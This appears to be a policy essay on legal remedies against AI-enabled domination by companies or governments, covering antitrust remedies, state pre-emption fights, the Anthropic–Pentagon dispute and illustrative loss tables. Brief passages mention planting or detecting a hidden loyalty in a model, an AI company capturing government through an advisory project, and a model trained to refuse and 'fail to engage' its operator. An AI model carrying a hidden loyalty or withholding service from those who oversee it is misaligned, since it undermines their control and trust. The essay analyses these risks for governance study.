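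Review clauses require a government to reconsider a remedy on a fixed date. In 1953 a judge found that the United Shoe Machinery Corporation had illegally monopolised the market for shoemaking machines. He refused to split the company and told both sides to report back after ten years. The government then asked for stronger measures, and in 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could order them if the first remedy had failed. The option of stronger measures had survived, but United Shoe did not agree to sell part of its business until 1969, 16 years after the original order.

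Sunset clauses go further by ending a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. They suit drastic powers, such as a power to seize a company, because if the alarm proves false, the power expires without a repeal. They suit audits and disclosure rules much less, because a company would find it easier to block a renewal vote than to win a vote for repeal. America's federal ban on assault weapons ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

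Mergers need a different tool, because two companies that have combined their staff and software are hard to separate. Facebook had owned Instagram for eight years by the time the FTC sued. An order to keep merged businesses separate prevents this problem while authorities decide. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, bought the cancer-testing company Grail in August 2021 while the European Commission was still reviewing the deal. The Commission ordered Illumina to run Grail as a separate business, and Illumina was able to spin it off in June 2024. That September, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had never had the authority to review the purchase. The order had kept separation possible, but in the meantime Illumina had paid for a company it could not integrate.

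Ministers also need to know what they would be acting on before they can use an option, so they need a register of who owns AI companies and who controls large amounts of computing power. Governments can easily abandon this kind of reporting, as the United States has shown. President Biden's October 2023 order required companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A 2021 law required most companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. If a register is public, people can copy the data and keep it after the government stops collecting it, which is an argument for publishing such registers where security allows.

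### Laws that stop later laws

Legislators can also close options. In the United States, the main dispute is over federal pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law. As of early December 2026, no federal statute generally barred states from regulating AI. The broadest attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

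The executive branch then tried other means. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a December 2025 order by President Trump set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that existing federal rules already override some state laws. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has this power. No court had settled the matter, but Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while lawsuits against the original were pending.

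Congress has meanwhile moved towards narrower bills. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which they introduced in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. One clause would bar states from placing new obligations on these developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. Such measures would help people notice emerging domination, so a state could lose the means of finding out that it needed to act.

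A three-year limit makes the bar reversible, at least on paper. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The limit's option value depends on whether a company could entrench itself in that time. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting rules fall hardest on small businesses. That burden matters under relative decline. His group also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

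On 19 November Trahan proposed a compromise, floor pre-emption, which would let states be stricter than the federal law but not weaker. Three days later the National Governors Association asked Congress to let states keep authority over consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Democrats will control both chambers from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so a floor now looks more likely than a ceiling. A floor would give companies a common minimum and leave states free to respond to problems Congress had missed. Judges or officials would have to decide which state laws count as stricter. Trahan had not yet published the full text of the proposal.

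### Google's search remedy

Judge Amit Mehta in Washington had to choose between a drastic remedy and a reversible one after he ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine on their devices. The government wanted him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop the payments. It also proposed holding a possible sale of Google's Android operating system in reserve, in case milder measures did not restore competition.

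In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused all three. He reasoned that Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restrictions, and that a ban on payments could badly hurt the companies that received them. He also thought that AI chatbots were already changing the market. He did ban exclusive contracts, and he required Google to give qualified rivals some of its search data and supply them with search results to show their own users. The judgment lasts six years. He later limited default contracts to one year.

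Judge Mehta said he was prepared to reconsider a payment ban if competition did not recover, which left that decision to him. He rejected the government's written trigger for Android. Option value supports much of this approach because chatbots were a source of new information, the sale of Chrome would have been hard to reverse, and the court could still act in a few years.

At a hearing on 30 October 2026, the judge said he was increasingly concerned about delays in preparing the remedies (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). Google has told the court that enforcers are demanding measures beyond his order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn both the monopoly finding and the remedy (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search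 Win*), and enforcers want it to stop the payments. The states argue that without a ban, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The court will hear the case in January (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

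The delay makes the reserved remedy less valuable, because nobody can judge whether sharing data restores competition until rivals have the data. If the sharing began 18 months late, a quarter of the six years would pass before the judge learned anything about its effects, while Google went on buying defaults. Still, Google is contesting the order in open court, and nobody suggests that the judge is afraid of the company. The case shows how a reserved remedy can lose value through delay, which is the main threat to it in a country with working courts.

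### An option its holder cannot use

Fear is a more serious threat. If officials were too afraid to use the standby power, the full package's loss under domination would rise from 35 to 55. If this happens with probability q, the expected loss under domination is 35 + 20q.

| Chance that the standby power fails (q) | Package's loss under domination | Package's largest regret | Probabilities of domination at which the package has the lowest expected loss |
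|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 | 15 | About 9% to 62.5% |
| 25% | 40 | 20 | About 12% to 56% |
| 50% | 45 | 25 | About 17% to 50% |
| 75% | 50 | 30 | About 29% to 45% |
| 90% | 53 | 33 | None |

The break-up's largest regret is 30, so a government that follows minimax regret keeps the package until q passes 75%. A government that relies on expected loss can be much more sensitive to q, depending on how likely it thinks domination is. If it puts the probability of domination at 10%, it drops the standby power once q passes 10%, because the power is then unlikely to be needed and too likely to fail. If it puts that probability at 25%, it keeps the power until q reaches 70%.

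These figures make the break-up look better than it is, because they leave out the chance that it isn't enforced. Suppose that q is 75%, that a break-up order issued today would also fail 75% of the time, and that a failed order leaves people as badly off as doing nothing. The break-up's loss under domination is then 20 + 0.75 × 80 = 80, and the package is better in both situations. So the objection is a reason to act at once only if officials could enforce an order now and would probably lose that ability later. A government in that position should act at once, but one whose officials are already afraid gains nothing by hurrying and first has to rebuild its ability to enforce anything.

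Parliament can lower q when it designs the power. It can let a court, or a citizen who has suffered harm, trigger the remedy, so that the company would have to intimidate many people instead of one minister. It can also make a ministry's contract with the developer end automatically unless an independent auditor certifies that another supplier could take over, so that frightened officials cannot help the company by doing nothing. Automatic ending is dangerous when no replacement exists, because benefit payments might stop. The rule therefore has to take effect in stages, starting while alternatives still exist.

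Regular drills would show whether q was rising. For one week a year, the tax office could run on a rival's systems, or on its own, and publish the results. A drill would cost money and cause some errors, which would be a waste if the country was only in relative decline. If a drill failed, ministers would learn that they were losing the ability to act later, and they would still have time to hire staff, pay a second supplier or order the break-up.

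## What if a remedy hands the excess power to someone else?

Drills and expiring contracts can protect a standby power from a company that frightens officials, but they do little to stop officials who want the power for themselves. The loss table has so far covered only domination by the company, yet a remedy that takes power from a company usually gives it to the government.

Suppose ministers in the country with dependent officials break up the developer, then choose who runs each successor company and which one gets the police contract. Before the breakup, a minister who wanted a list of opposition donors needed the developer's help, and the developer could refuse. Afterward, he needs only the help of a manager he appointed. A public commission that held half of a company's votes could give him a similar way to get such a list.

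The reverse can also happen. A parliament afraid of its ministers might forbid them to run their own AI systems or to order a supplier to keep a service going. Ministers could no longer misuse those powers, but they also couldn't stop the developer from cutting off the benefits agency.

### How a remedy can backfire

80,000 Hours says that government oversight of AI companies may make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. An inspector with enough access to find a model's hidden loyalty to a chief executive might also have enough to plant a loyalty to the president.

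The other is that warnings may start a scramble. If everyone thinks that everyone else is consolidating power, each has a reason to move first. Suppose a company and a government must each choose between restraint and a power grab, with these invented losses:

| | The other side holds back | The other side grabs power |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | 80 |
| Grab power | 20 | 60 |

If p is the probability that the other side will grab power, the expected loss is 80p from holding back and 20(1 − p) + 60p from grabbing. Grabbing is better once p passes 50%. An alarming report that raised both sides' estimates from 40% to 60% could therefore lead both to grab power, though each would have preferred that neither did.

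80,000 Hours suggests using less adversarial language and doing more work on audits and transparency, which a power-seeker would find harder to misuse than a detailed study of how to take power. It describes both dangers as possible but gives no examples. Stead and Hobbs call a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US military a "warning shot", and the dispute is a useful test of both arguments.

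### Anthropic and the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the main account of what followed, and the two sides mostly do not dispute its facts. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

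On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, rested on two laws. The next morning Under Secretary Emil Michael told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by email that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

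The public disagreement was more about who should decide on the two uses than about the uses themselves. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by WFMD said the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Hegseth objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful military operations. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) accepted that the Department may choose its contractors, but objected to the use of a law against sabotage to punish a company for its public statements and negotiating position.

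Anthropic sued in two courts, because a different court hears challenges under each law. They reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate one |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Department won, by two votes to one |
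| Why the government acted, according to the court | To retaliate for criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Practical effect | Blocks the ban across government and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic | Lets the Department keep Anthropic out of its own systems and contract work |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected the court to grant the rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

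### To someone who fears company power

In one reading, a private company tried to set limits on an elected government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on. Michael told the court that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, officers in an emergency might have had to wait for a company's permission.

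The appeals court's majority raised a related concern. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits by training them into Claude, so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

The undisputed evidence shows that once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the Department asks it. The Department and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. But any limit Anthropic had trained into the model would remain after delivery, and testing might miss it. This concern applies to every supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. In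 the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of that kind.

The best reason to doubt that Anthropic dominated anyone came from Hegseth, who told the company that the Department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. The ministries in the country with working courts could also turn to other suppliers, though that check weakens if one company's model is much better than the rest. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos Preview around April, while the government was still defending its ban in court. They may have done so because the injunction allowed it and the model was useful, or because they already found the leading supplier hard to do without.

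### To someone who fears state power

In the other reading, the government tried to ruin a company for saying no. Governments that automate surveillance and warfare need fewer people who could refuse an order, so a supplier's refusal matters more. Hegseth's order went well beyond finding another supplier, since it would have stopped a military caterer from using Claude to write its invoices. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and the government offered no evidence against this. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company.

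The appeals court's ruling worries this observer more, because it may outlast the dispute. Congress passed the 2018 law it applied with Russian and Chinese suppliers in mind, but under the majority's reading, the government does not need to show hostile intent. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to use the law against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The majority also excused the Department for skipping the advance notice the law requires, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

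Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being called a security threat. Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. But the majority reviewed the Department's reasons and found them adequate.

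Neither side yet dominated the other by the definition used here. The Department could buy from someone else, and Anthropic could go to court. The government obeyed Judge Lin's preliminary order for more than five months before she made it permanent, which is good evidence that the courts still constrained it. If one developer became the only usable supplier, or judges began accepting almost any national security claim, one of those checks would disappear.

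The case supports the first backfire argument better than the second. Congress created a power against foreign sabotage, and a later government used it against a domestic company in a dispute over contract terms. A parliament that created a standby power against a dominating developer would run the same risk if the trigger were as broad as "any person". Judge Lin's remedy is more encouraging, because it restrained the government but left the Department free to drop Anthropic by ordinary means.

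There are some signs of a scramble. Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in his January essay, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael's memo justifying the designation listed Anthropic's increasingly hostile dealings with the press as one reason its risk had grown. But the two sides were still exchanging contract drafts on 4 March, so their mutual alarm did not stop them from bargaining.

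### One state project or several developers

A government that fears both companies and rival states might bring all advanced AI development into a single government project. 80,000 Hours explains why having a sole developer could be safer. Without competitors, the developer would have less reason to neglect precautions, and fewer people would have dangerous capabilities. But the struggle to become that developer might make everyone else more willing to take risks, so the danger could rise before it fell.

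Public ownership would not settle who controls such a project. In the Apex AI scenario, Washington secretly merges all American AI development into Project Fortress out of fear of China. The council that Apex's systems advise runs the project. Apex uses its early lead to win three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security, data analysis and advisers. The company's executives end up steering the government that took over their industry.

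According to Qureshi, Hadshar is sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI and worries about international bodies that would put all AI development in one institution. She and the philosopher Will MacAskill prefer a model based on Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run a shared network of communications satellites. Under their model, an international body would govern advanced AI and contract with several competing developers.

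Such a body could replace a developer that abused its position, and no single government would own the technology. But competition also makes each developer's refusal less useful. Suppose each developer has an independent 30% chance of refusing an unlawful order. A government with one outside supplier would be stopped 30% of the time. A government that could choose among four would be stopped only if all four refused, a probability of 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. The Anthropic dispute fits this pattern. According to a news article in the court record, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In January, Hegseth had also ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use", so a large customer can impose the same terms on all its suppliers.

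The international body's own rules would therefore have to provide the protection against governments. If one member could rewrite the contracts, having several developers would be little safer than a state project. Intelsat is an imperfect precedent because the United States began with about 61% of the votes. Having several developers would also keep some of the pressure to race, and on the earlier figures, having four holders instead of one would raise the yearly chance of a theft from 1% to about 4%.

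### A third column in the loss table

The loss table can include a case where a government is more likely to dominate. The numbers in this new column are invented, like the others. The table omits the option of doing nothing because that option's regret of 80 under a dominating company already rules it out.

| Remedy | Loss under relative decline | Loss if the company dominates | Loss if the government dominates | Largest regret |
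|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 0 | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Transfers plus checks | 3 | 55 | 60 | 35 |
| Full package | 5 | 35 | 75 | 15 |
| Forced break-up | 30 | 20 | 100 | 40 |

Transfers score badly in the new column because people would depend on payments that ministers could stop. A break-up scores worst because it removes the strongest organisation able to refuse ministers. Audits, disclosure and whistleblower protection can expose a ministry as well as a company, so transfers plus these checks score best, though a loss of 60 is still heavy. The full package scores 15 worse because ministers would also hold the standby power.

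The package still has the smallest maximum regret. Its regret in the new column is 75 − 60 = 15, the same as under a dominating company. Transfers plus checks would have a smaller maximum regret only if the package's loss in the new column exceeded 95, which would raise the package's regret above 35. The worst-case rule, however, would switch from the break-up to transfers plus checks, whose largest loss is 60.

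The figure of 95 depends on the list of remedies, none of which was designed to restrain a government. Adding a remedy that cut the loss in the new column below 40 would raise the package's regret above 35, and transfers plus checks would then replace the package unless the new remedy did even better.

Suppose instead that a government wants to minimize expected loss and puts the total probability of domination at 25%. It should choose the package over transfers plus checks only if at least 15 of those 25 percentage points are for domination by the company. A citizen who thought the company and the government equally dangerous would therefore support the audits and oppose the standby power.

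Parliament could change that citizen's mind by moving the trigger from ministers to a court. If this cut the package's loss under a dominating government from 75 to 65, the company's share would need to be only 11 of the 25 points, so someone who split the probability evenly would support the package.
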